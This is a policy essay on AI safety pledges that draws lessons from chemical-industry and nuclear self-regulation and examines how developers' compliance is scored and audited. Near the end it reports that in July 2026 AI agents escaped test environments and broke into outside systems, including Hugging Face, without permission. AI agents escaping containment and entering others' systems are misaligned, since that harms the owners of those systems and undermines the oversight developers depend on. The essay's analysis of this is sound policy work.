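
### Responsible Care before outside checks

The US chemical industry's main trade association launched a scheme called Responsible Care in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Jennifer Nash's study of US trade associations' environmental codes notes that they appeared in industries that people thought untrustworthy, unable to control themselves or inherently unsafe.

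Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The practices required companies to make an effort but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much, and could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

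King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, could test the chemical industry's Responsible Care scheme because US law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members, by roughly a twentieth of a standard deviation a year. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, so they were cautious about saying that membership did harm, but more confident that it hadn't helped.

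After 1990, non-members' annual reduction in emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

Slow improvement could also reflect the kind of company that joined. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate this from the effect of membership by predicting membership from facts that should not affect the plant being studied. For example, if Dow Chemical is under pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining adds less to the company's costs, but the pressure gives Dow no direct reason to change a plant in Louisiana. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution at all plants was falling by about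 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of that decline.

That figure is less certain than it looks. In an earlier draft with a smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average effect on pollution per employee in most versions of the analysis, and increases of 7–9% in only a few. None of these average estimates shows that members cut pollution faster than non-members.

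The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was less than a quarter as large. One plausible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion wrecks a company's own plant and injures its own staff, while routine emissions mostly harm people living nearby. If so, an AI pledge without sanctions should work better against failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its model weights, than against harm to other people.

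Nobody could repeat these studies on a current AI pledge, because they relied on thousands of plants, a public measure of harm that the companies had not chosen, and a large group of similar companies that never joined. AI has a handful of leading developers and no agreed measure of safety. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that schemes in concentrated industries are hard to evaluate because almost every company joins at the same time. Drafters could make evaluation a little easier by collecting the same test results from each developer for a year before the duties begin, much as the emissions records began two years before Responsible Care.

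### Who joins a scheme without sanctions

King and Lenox also found that large companies, companies with well-known names and companies that mainly made chemicals were more likely to be members in 1990. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. General Electric made a lot of chemicals too, but few people thought of it as a chemical company, so it had less to lose. By the same reasoning, Anthropic and OpenAI have more at stake in the reputation of AI than Amazon does, and would be more willing to pay to protect it.

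Dirty companies were also more likely to join, both those in dirty lines of business and those that polluted more than others in the same line. Economists call it adverse selection when a benefit attracts the people or companies its providers least want. A heavy polluter could expect more lawsuits and protests, so it had more use for a membership that made it look responsible. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may instead have reported their emissions more carefully and so only looked dirtier.

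To find out whether sanctions keep such companies away, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association schemes across a sample of more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) summarises the results. At least one scheme tended to attract dirtier firms, and another tended to attract cleaner ones. The schemes that avoided attracting polluters had expelled members for breaking the rules, and the less successful ones had not. Lenox rightly presents the link between expulsions and who joins as a conjecture, since the four schemes differ in many other ways. Responsible Care's managers had threatened to expel persistent offenders but never did so in its first decade.

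Adverse selection is possible in AI, because outsiders find it hard to tell a careful developer from a careless one and signing a pledge brings some credit. But it probably works differently than in the chemical industry, where hundreds of obscure companies could decide to apply. Governments usually invite AI developers, and an announcement without the most famous names would look like a failure, so a convener has a reason to admit a large developer with a poor record. An expulsion rule might not deter that developer either, if it knows that the convener needs it to stay.

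Lenox divides companies into four groups according to whether they join and whether they do the work. Leaders do both, free riders do neither, "laggards" only join, and "loners" only do the work. Because some companies are loners, a developer's absence from a pledge is weak evidence about its safety. Lenox suggests that some clean companies may have stayed out of Responsible Care because its dirty members would have harmed their reputation.

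### Early and late joiners

When a firm signs can also indicate how seriously it will cooperate. In the Climate Challenge programme, electric utilities made voluntary agreements with the US Department of Energy to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, found that early joiners were more likely to cooperate in substance, while late joiners were more likely to cooperate only symbolically. They attribute the difference to the different pressures on the two groups. Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, cite the programme when describing a split between firms that obtained substantial results and firms that made only a token effort.

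A similar gap separates the first signatories of the 2023 White House commitments from the later ones. But in such a young industry, signing late is weak evidence of insincerity, because a developer may have had no powerful model when the pledge began or may not have been invited.

Late joiners still need different entry terms. The first signatories help build the pledge's reputation without knowing whether they will succeed, and later signatories benefit from that work. A convener could therefore ask a late applicant to complete the first duty before announcing its name. If the original members had a year to publish a safety framework, the newcomer would publish its framework first and sign afterwards. This adds little burden for an honest applicant apart from the delay, and makes a purely symbolic signature less attractive.

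### After Responsible Care required certification

The chemical association tightened its scheme in 2002. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme answered Lenox's criticism by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member also had to be certified by independent auditors. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

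Two studies of the certification rule are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at non-member plants and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

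| Study | Sample | Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants of about 1,500 firms, 1987–1996 | Non-members in the industry | Toxicity-weighted emissions | Slower improvement, or no significant difference |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants of 1,759 firms, 1988–2001 | Statistically similar plants of non-members | Toxicity-weighted pollution | 15.9% higher |
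| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants of 1,867 firms, 1988–2001 | Plants of non-members, corrected for who joins | Accidents a year per 100 plants | 2.99 fewer, or 0.66 fewer by matching |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Members and non-members, before and after certification | Emissions | None discernible |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants of 566 firms, 1996–2010 | Members and non-members, before and after certification | Probability and severity of accidents | None significant |

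Certification could have had a small benefit that year-to-year variation hides in the last two rows. But in an earlier draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) give details that make a weak effect unsurprising. Auditors checked that a company had a system for setting environmental goals, assessing progress and correcting mistakes, but the scheme didn't require emissions to fall by any set amount. Laws and regulations also grew to cover more of the activities in Responsible Care, from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, so non-members had to do most of the same things.

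Results are more favourable for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also relies on outside audits. Vidovic and colleagues consider Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) the two most systematic studies. The two studies used different methods to compare certified and uncertified facilities over time, and both found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more, even though the audit findings stayed private. However, a 2005 study by King and colleagues found that certification was unrelated to reductions in emissions.

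Responsible Care's certification was modelled on ISO 14001, yet it did not work and ISO 14001 seems to have. This may be because facilities choose whether to seek an ISO certificate, and those already improving may be the most likely to want one. Responsible Care made every existing member get certified, including the reluctant ones. The studies of ISO 14001 tried to correct for this self-selection, but doing so completely is hard. An AI pledge that makes audits compulsory for all its members would resemble Responsible Care more than ISO 14001, so its drafters shouldn't count on results as good as ISO 14001's.

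Checking only management systems is an even greater weakness for AI. The chemical association could have set an emissions target but chose not to. AI developers have no agreed numerical equivalent, so an auditor is likely to end up checking whether a developer has a process for assessing risk. Responsible Care's members also renewed their certificates every three years. A chemical plant may change little in that time, but a developer can replace its flagship model several times and may also rewrite its testing process.

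### The nuclear operators' institute

The strongest example of self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the companies that run American nuclear power plants set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. King and Lenox report that the political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Peer inspection, insurance and a regulator all supported INPO.

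The Nuclear Regulatory Commission seems to have mattered a great deal. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the commission its private assessment. The commission could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers could therefore lose the right to run its plant.

Rees's verdict is one scholar's detailed account of one scheme, and it lacks the comparison group that the chemical studies had. Nearly every operator belonged to INPO, so nobody can say how similar plants would have fared without it. It is also hard to know which of INPO's features an AI pledge most needs to copy. King and Lenox identify three differences between INPO and Responsible Care, and each matters to AI in a different way.

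| What helped INPO | Does it apply to frontier developers? |
|---|---|
| Few companies took part | Yes, among the leaders, though more developers follow close behind |
| Government regulation reduced competition between operators | No, because developers compete for the same customers and staff |
| A regulator could inspect plants and close them | Not in the US, where the government's testing centre has no comparable power |

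Nuclear operators could compare their mistakes without much fear of losing customers to one another, but an AI developer that admits to a serious flaw may lose a contract the same week. This makes an INPO-style exchange harder for AI. Members could still report to a central body that removes company names before passing on the lessons, although with only six members, they would probably guess which company had made the report.

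The plants were also more alike than AI models are, and their operators agreed on what a dangerous failure looked like, so an inspector who had run one reactor could judge another. An experienced tester from one AI developer could recognise careless work at a rival, but would have less basis for saying that the rival's model was safe enough.

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who are independent of the members and know enough to judge them. They present this as a hypothesis, based only on the contrast between two schemes. It applies to AI as a design principle, although somebody would still have to give the outsiders the information and power they would need.

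### A small core with open entry

These findings favour starting with a small group that accepts demanding terms. A large membership did not make Responsible Care effective, and INPO had few companies to watch. But a group that stays small by keeping rivals out may become a cartel, or at least look like one. Publishing the entry terms and admitting any developer that meets them would reduce this risk.

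Developers that can't or won't meet the full terms could still join a second tier with engagement duties only, such as passing on warnings about jailbreaks. The convener should list this tier under a different name. If everyone appears on a single list, the public can't tell which companies accepted the more demanding duties, and those companies lose part of their reward for doing so.

A strict pledge can also be hard to start, because the first developer to comply may lose customers to those still deciding. Drafters can solve this by making the expensive duties take effect only once enough named competitors have signed. If the pledge needs all five leading developers, though, any one of them can block it by refusing. Requiring only four of the five removes that veto but lets one developer stay out and still benefit. For misuse risks, one developer staying out may be enough to remove the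 pledge's whole value.

Conveners should measure a pledge's coverage by what its members control rather than by how many members it has. In 1990, fewer than one in ten US chemical firms belonged to Responsible Care, but those firms owned about a third of the plants. Even very high coverage would do more to prevent accidents than misuse, because a criminal needs only one capable model from a developer outside the pledge.

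### Who is missing from the current pledges

By this measure, the Accord of September 2026 covers several leading American developers and nobody else's. The Seoul commitments of 2024 reach further.

| Companies | Seoul commitments, as of February 2025 | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon and Microsoft (US) | Signed | Absent |
| Mistral (France) and Cohere (Canada) | Signed | Absent |
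| Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI (China) | Signed | Absent |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI (China) | Absent | Absent |

The absence of Amazon and Microsoft matters because both develop models and rent out the computers that run other companies' models. Both have published safety frameworks, but the Accord's duties on auditors and board oversight don't apply to them.

A Chinese developer could hardly join the Accord, which American companies signed with an American president. But nationality need not keep Chinese companies out of a pledge with other conveners, since three of them signed the Seoul pledge. Chinese developers also made a separate set of commitments to their own industry alliance in December 2024. Some of China's most important developers, however, did not sign the Seoul pledge.

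Where politics rules out a common pledge, developers in two countries could sign separate pledges with the same duties. The weakness of this arrangement is that each side may doubt the other's audits. An American developer would want to know that an auditor in China was independent of the company and of the government, and a Chinese developer would want the same assurance about an auditor in America. The developers could start with duties that outsiders can check from anywhere, such as publishing a test report with every release, because anyone with access to the model could repeat some of the tests.

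Open-weight developers, which let anyone download the weights of some or all of their models, pose a different problem from Chinese developers, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are both. Meta and Mistral have also released model weights, so the problem would remain whether a pledge excluded Chinese companies or included all of them.

Developers can meet many safety duties only while they control the model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user, fix a newly discovered jailbreak or withdraw the model. Once it releases the weights, it can't do any of this for copies that others hold, and anyone with modest skill can train away the model's refusals. An open-weight developer therefore can't keep a pledge to monitor misuse of those copies.

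The drafter could leave out open-weight models, but the pledge would then miss the models with the fewest safeguards. The drafter could also forbid the release of weights, but open-weight developers are unlikely to sign that. A more promising duty is to test each model before release, after someone has tried hard to remove its safeguards as a criminal would. If the stripped model crosses a stated danger threshold, the developer keeps the weights private, and otherwise it can publish them. This duty suits open-weight developers because it applies before they publish the weights, which they can't undo.

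AI pledges have no power over developers that stay out, just as Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, had none over companies that didn't join. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care in Australia, suggests that most companies' voluntary compliance may depend on somebody forcing the code on the minority that would otherwise free ride. Forcing them would usually take a law, and a national law reaches foreign developers only when they do business in that country. It can do even less about model weights that are already on thousands of private computers.

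### What a lag behind the leaders means

Developers outside a pledge matter less if they take a long time to reach capabilities that the leaders already have. This lag can differ between writing software and planning a laboratory experiment, and it changes with each major release. A drafter therefore needs a recent estimate of the lag for the particular danger that the pledge covers, rather than an overall ranking of models.

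Suppose outsiders are six months behind the members. In January the members' best model becomes able to find and exploit weaknesses in hospital networks, and every member adds effective safeguards. In July an outsider releases an equally capable model without safeguards. The pledge has then delayed access to this capability without safeguards by six months, provided nobody steals a member's model in the meantime.

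The value of those months depends on what defenders do with them. If the members warn hospitals and software companies in January, defenders may fix many of the weaknesses by July. A six-month delay helps less against engineered viruses because new vaccines and better ventilation take longer to provide. A small, strict pledge with a known lag should therefore include a duty to tell defenders what is coming. Otherwise, they may not learn of the danger until July, when the delay is over.

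The lag also limits how much caution members can exercise without losing their lead. If each new model spends two extra months in testing, a six-month lead over the outsiders falls to four. A three-month lead would fall to one, which a competitor's surprise release could eliminate. These figures assume that outsiders progress independently of the leaders. If outsiders mostly copy the leaders' published methods or train on the leaders' outputs, they will slow down when the leaders do, and members will keep more of their lead.

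Persuading outsiders to join may not help if the pledge, like the Seoul commitments, covers only models at the frontier. A developer that always trails by six months could sign and argue that the duties never applied to it. Drafters can avoid this by setting the threshold at a specific capability, such as helping an untrained person break into a hospital's network. The duties would then apply to each developer once its model had that capability, however far ahead the leaders were.

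## Writing duties that can be checked and scoring compliance

Setting a threshold at a specific capability settles which models a duty covers. People may still disagree about whether a company has performed the duty, but drafters can prevent much of that disagreement with better wording.

### Six parts of a checkable duty

The White House commitments of 2023 required companies to keep unreleased model weights in an "appropriately secure environment". A developer that guards its weights like gold bars could claim to have done this, and so could one that keeps them behind a shared password. To make such a duty checkable, a drafter has to take six steps:

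1. Name the actor. Developers often train models on computers that another company owns, so the duty should fall on the developer wherever the weights are.
2. Choose an act that an outsider would recognise, such as hiring, publishing or deleting something.
3. Define the object, meaning which models and which copies of them. A thief can use a backup as easily as the original.
4. Set a date for the first performance and an interval for repeating it.
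5. Specify the evidence that the company will publish.
6. List the permitted exceptions, and make companies announce when they use one.

One part of the duty to protect weights might then read:

> Each signatory will hire an outside security firm to try to copy the weights of every model above the capability threshold, including backups. The first attempt will end by 30 June 2027, and others will follow at least every 12 months. Ninety days after each attempt, the signatory will publish the firm's name, the systems it attacked and whether it succeeded. The signatory may withhold details that would help a thief, if it lists the kinds of detail withheld and gives the details themselves to the pledge's auditor.

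The 90 days give a company time to repair whatever the firm found. Every signatory waits the same length of time because, if only companies with something to repair could wait, thieves would know from a request for a delay that an attack had worked.

Exact wording goes out of date. A test that challenges today's defences may be easy to pass in two years, and a company that has promised one particular test may stop looking for better ones. Drafters can reduce this problem by stating the purpose in the pledge and putting the tests in an appendix that the convener revises every year. Signatories should have to meet the old appendix until the new one takes effect, so that a late revision doesn't suspend the duty.

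### Scoring an invented company

Testing is only one part of keeping weights safe. The table splits the whole duty into five yes-or-no questions and gives the answers for Dunmore, an invented developer that wants a perfect score as cheaply as possible. The last column shows how a drafter might fix each question.

| Question | What Dunmore does | Repaired question |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company published which job roles can copy the weights? | Yes. It lists one role, "technical staff", which covers 900 people. | Has the auditor confirmed that fewer than 50 people can copy the weights? |
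| Must two people approve every transfer of weights out of the secure system? | Yes. Any two of the 900 will do, and most approve within seconds. | Must one of them work in security, outside the team that wants the transfer? |
| Does an insider-threat programme with a named head cover everyone with access? | Yes. The head spends two hours a month on it. | Do full-time staff review every transfer within a day? |
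| Has an outside firm tried to steal the weights in the past 12 months? | Yes. It had two days and could not touch the backups. | Did the firm have at least 30 days and a free choice of targets? |
| Has the company published the number of thefts it knows of? | Yes. It reports none, but it deletes its access records after a week. | Has it also kept its access records for at least a year? |

Dunmore gets five out of five on the original questions and zero on the repaired ones.

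Suppose that at a second developer, Selby, 30 people can copy the weights, a full-time team reviews every transfer, and outside testers spend two months a year looking for weaknesses. Selby publishes nothing about this. A scorer who relies on public documents has to give Selby zero out of five, so Selby gets 0% and Dunmore gets 100%, even though Dunmore's weights would be easier to steal.

The repaired questions would correct the ranking, but only someone with access to both companies could answer them. Adding up the answers can still mislead, because a thief needs only one way in. A company that scores four out of five may be as exposed as one that scores two. For duties of this kind, it is safer to publish the answers separately or to count the duty as met only when every answer is yes.

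### The White House commitments, scored

Wang and colleagues had to write their questions after companies had signed the eight White House commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using words taken from the pledge. The duty to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators.

The researchers then searched for what each of the 16 signatories had published about its own conduct up to 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, which made the comparison fairer because every company controlled the evidence about itself. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. If an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship model.

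Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, compared with about half if both had guessed, choosing "yes" as often as it appears in the final scores. They settled the other 117 by discussion, and attributed much of the disagreement to the pledge's ambiguous wording and the uneven detail in companies' documents. Drafters could run the same test before signing day by giving two people the draft duties and a file on an invented company, then rewriting any question they answer differently.

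OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, IBM 53%, and Nvidia and Salesforce 50%. Six companies scored between 37% and 47%, and Apple came last with 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed more than 15 months before it.

Wang and colleagues give the average score as 52%, 53% or 54%, depending on the version of the abstract. The detailed scores add up to 256 out of 480 points, or 53.3%.

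Security of model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. The abstract gives the average as 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero, but the results section gives 22.9%. The figures differ because Palantir has a zero in the text but full marks in the table of scores.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. But six of the first seven were members of the Frontier Model Forum and had the six highest scores, so the data can't separate the effect of signing early from that of belonging to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, much like the later signatories.

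### What a low or a high score can hide

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Adobe reported testing its Firefly image generator internally, but got no point for internal red-teaming because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Amazon described several kinds of red-teaming, but got no point for reporting on it because it left out the results. Either company may have tested more carefully than a rival that published a better account of its testing. Since most of the commitments didn't require publication, a company could keep them without publishing anything and still score badly.

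A company's silence is weaker evidence of inaction for some duties than for others. Companies have a good reason not to disclose how they protect model weights, but no such reason to hide a bug bounty, which only works if outsiders know about it. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report faults, most likely because they had no suitable programme.

Some high scores took little effort to earn. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 also got a point for reporting what their models can do, which is hard to distinguish from advertising. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

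Companies could also earn points on indicators that didn't apply to them. The commitment on marking AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and got full marks by default. Those marks included the point for working with industry peers on a technical framework, so the near-perfect record on that indicator is poor evidence that companies keep promises to cooperate. Anthropic received four of its 24 points by default. Without the four inapplicable indicators, its score would fall only from 80% to 77%, but a company with 11 points, including the same four, would drop from 37% to 27%. Scorers should mark such indicators "not applicable" and leave them out of the total.

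Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, targeted and publicly verifiable. A precise commitment states its goal and what evidence would be enough to show compliance. Commitments should target particular companies or one stage of building and supplying AI, because a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for a company that hardly develops models. The public could verify compliance through, for example, a report six months after signing that lists what the company did for each commitment.

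Such a report should also identify what the company was doing before it signed. Anthropic has a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each of its voluntary commitments, and other developers could copy this with little effort. But a company's own account needs checking. Salesforce, for instance, claimed credit for its bug bounty programme without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems.

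### Who published the frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with a framework and another 13 that had promised one.

Several more frameworks appeared around the deadline. In March, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared policies, including those of Nvidia, Cohere, xAI and Magic. xAI's was a draft, and the company released the final version in August. A strict scorer would count xAI as late, but the pledge did not specify whether a draft counts.

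By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 published policies. Twenty companies had signed the pledge by then, so eight had still not published a policy ten months after the deadline. They were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. 01.AI and MiniMax had joined only days before the summit and could hardly have met the deadline, but that doesn't explain why they still had no published policy ten months later.

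Publishing a document was also the easiest part of the promise. METR checked the 12 policies for nine common elements, some of which the Seoul text specifically requires.

| Element | Policies that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |
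| A process for updating the policy | 12 |

Only six companies had thresholds and both kinds of halting condition: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A journalist could therefore accurately report either that 60% of signatories had kept their promise to publish a framework or that 30% had published one with the most important parts. Even the 30% figure is generous, because METR recorded whether each element was present, not how good it was.

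### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the quality of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Each company got between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and commitments worded "we may consider" scored lower than those worded "we will".

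Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) scored highest and Cohere (8%) lowest, with a median of 18%. The scores look very low partly because the criteria describe what older industries took decades to develop. It is fairer to compare them with what AI companies have already shown they can write. A framework that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A company could adopt that framework without inventing any new provisions, but it would have to accept every duty that any of its rivals has accepted.

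The frameworks scored highest on how companies decide whether to go ahead with a model, with 10 of the 12 getting at least 50%. They scored very badly on independence, and all 12 got zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Most qualified important actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "as appropriate". Some also measured risk relative to competitors' models, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking a rule.

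These scores, too, depend on what companies write. Amazon had the best score for protecting model weights, 74%, because its framework has nearly three pages on security and specifies the encryption standards it uses. Wang and colleagues, using other documents and a different test, had given Amazon one point out of three on the same subject. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a careful company that writes little and overrate one that writes well but doesn't follow through. They also can't tell whether a threshold is sensible. A company could earn the points by defining a threshold clearly, but set it so high that no model reaches it before doing harm.

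The study has two further limits. The researchers work at SaferAI, which helped to write G42's framework, and that framework came third with 24%. They disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so anyone can check whether they were lenient. The top score went to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* has since listed version 3.1.

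### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Outsiders may dispute whether a developer published its test results on time even when it has kept to its framework. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and labelled it "experimental". It released the model without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests.

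Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had already tested the model for safety. She said that because the release was experimental, the card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and outside experts complained that it had too little detail to show whether Google was keeping its promises.

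The dispute resumed in August, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google told Time that it was fulfilling them, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers rigorously checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

The two sides were partly arguing about different duties. Google's reply addressed whether it had tested the model, while its critics wanted to know what the tests had found and why the public had to wait. On timing, the purpose of the pledge favoured the critics, because a safety report is most useful before millions of people start using a model. But Google could defend itself on the wording, because neither text sets a deadline. The Seoul text requires public transparency, and the White House text requires a report on each significant new model.

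A better clause would require the report by the time anyone outside the company can use the model, whatever the company calls that version. It could exempt a trial with, say, up to 1,000 named testers for 30 days. Google could then have run a real experiment without a public report, but couldn't have offered the model to the general public without one.

Like Google, xAI has released a model before publishing its documentation. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

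### The AI Safety Index and shrinking promises

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest regular scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which range from current harms to preparations for losing control of an advanced model. They based their grades on public material and an optional company survey.

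| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Seoul framework (Stelling and colleagues) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
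| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

Anthropic's scores of 80% and 34% are compatible because they measure different things. The 80% is the share of a fairly easy pledge for which the company had published evidence, while the 34% is how closely a single document matched practice in far older industries. The companies' ranking is more informative than the size of their scores, but it also depends on what is measured. Meta's framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's because it described specific ways a model could lead to catastrophe and used firmer language, but Meta scored clearly lower in the Index.

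The survey helps where companies have published nothing. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered it for the first time for the December 2025 edition, which gave the public new information. A convener could send every signatory a similar list of questions each year. The replies would still be companies' own claims, but a company's failure to answer a direct question is more informative than the absence of a web page.

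The Index covers more than compliance, including matters that no joint pledge mentions, such as work for the military. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger points, a problem that anyone scoring compliance needs to watch for. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reads this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place.

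If a scorer compares a developer's conduct only with its current promises, the developer can raise its score by weakening a promise. Suppose a developer makes ten promises and keeps seven, so it scores 70%. If it deletes the three it was breaking, it scores 100% without changing its conduct. Scorers should therefore keep a copy of the text the developer signed and report conduct against both the original and the current version.

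### Signs of tick-box compliance

No single sign proves that a company is complying only on paper. A company that knows the signs can imitate some of them, so the most useful signs are the ones that are hard to fake.

The best evidence of real compliance is a decision that a company changed because of the duty. A company that takes its tests seriously will eventually delay a release, remove a feature or retrain a model because of a result, and it can describe at least one such case. If a developer has tested a dozen models and never changed a plan, either its models were remarkably safe or the tests had no influence on its decisions. A delay can have other causes, so a scorer should ask which test result led to it and who made the decision.

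Honest reports also contain failures. A security firm given a month and a free choice of targets will usually find a weakness, so a company that publishes only clean results has probably limited the tests or selected what to report. In the worked example, Dunmore's report of zero thefts should have led readers to ask how long it kept its records.

Outsiders can easily see whether a company publishes its test report before or after a release. A report that appears weeks after the release may describe tests that came too late to influence it, or the company may have finished the tests in time and been slow to publish them. Dating each test in the report would show which had happened.

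Loosening a rule just as it starts to bind deserves particular suspicion. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which, as Stelling and colleagues point out, exceeded those thresholds on cyberattack tests. The final framework, in August, no longer included them. xAI may have had a good technical reason, since early thresholds are often badly chosen. But a company with such a reason can publish it alongside the old and new wording, preferably before it has a model that exceeds the old thresholds.

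Real compliance also requires people with enough time to do the work and someone with the authority to stop a release. Dunmore had a named head of insider security who spent two hours a month on the job. An outsider can ask how many people work full-time on a duty, whom they report to, and whether anyone has overruled them in the past year. Most existing pledges don't require companies to answer, so drafters who want the answers should make them part of the published evidence.

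## Arranging outside checks

Selby, the invented developer that scored zero for protecting its model weights, guarded them better than Dunmore, which scored 100%. Anyone with access to both companies' records could have found this out in a few days. In an external assurance pledge, a developer promises to give an outside checker that access, but a short pledge leaves out details such as who pays the checker, what the checker may see and publish, and whether anyone has to fix the faults the checker finds. The six signatories of the Accord are working out these details now.

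### The summer before the Accord

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, a group of the company's agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic then reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test and entered other people's systems without permission, and Meta reported that a model had reached beyond its test environment.

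On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to bring embedded evaluators into his company, in an essay that also proposed coordinating the pace of AI development. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems, records or staff. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Both companies signed the Accord on 29 September, but it requires only an independent assessment and doesn't mention embedding evaluators.

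### Four layers of control

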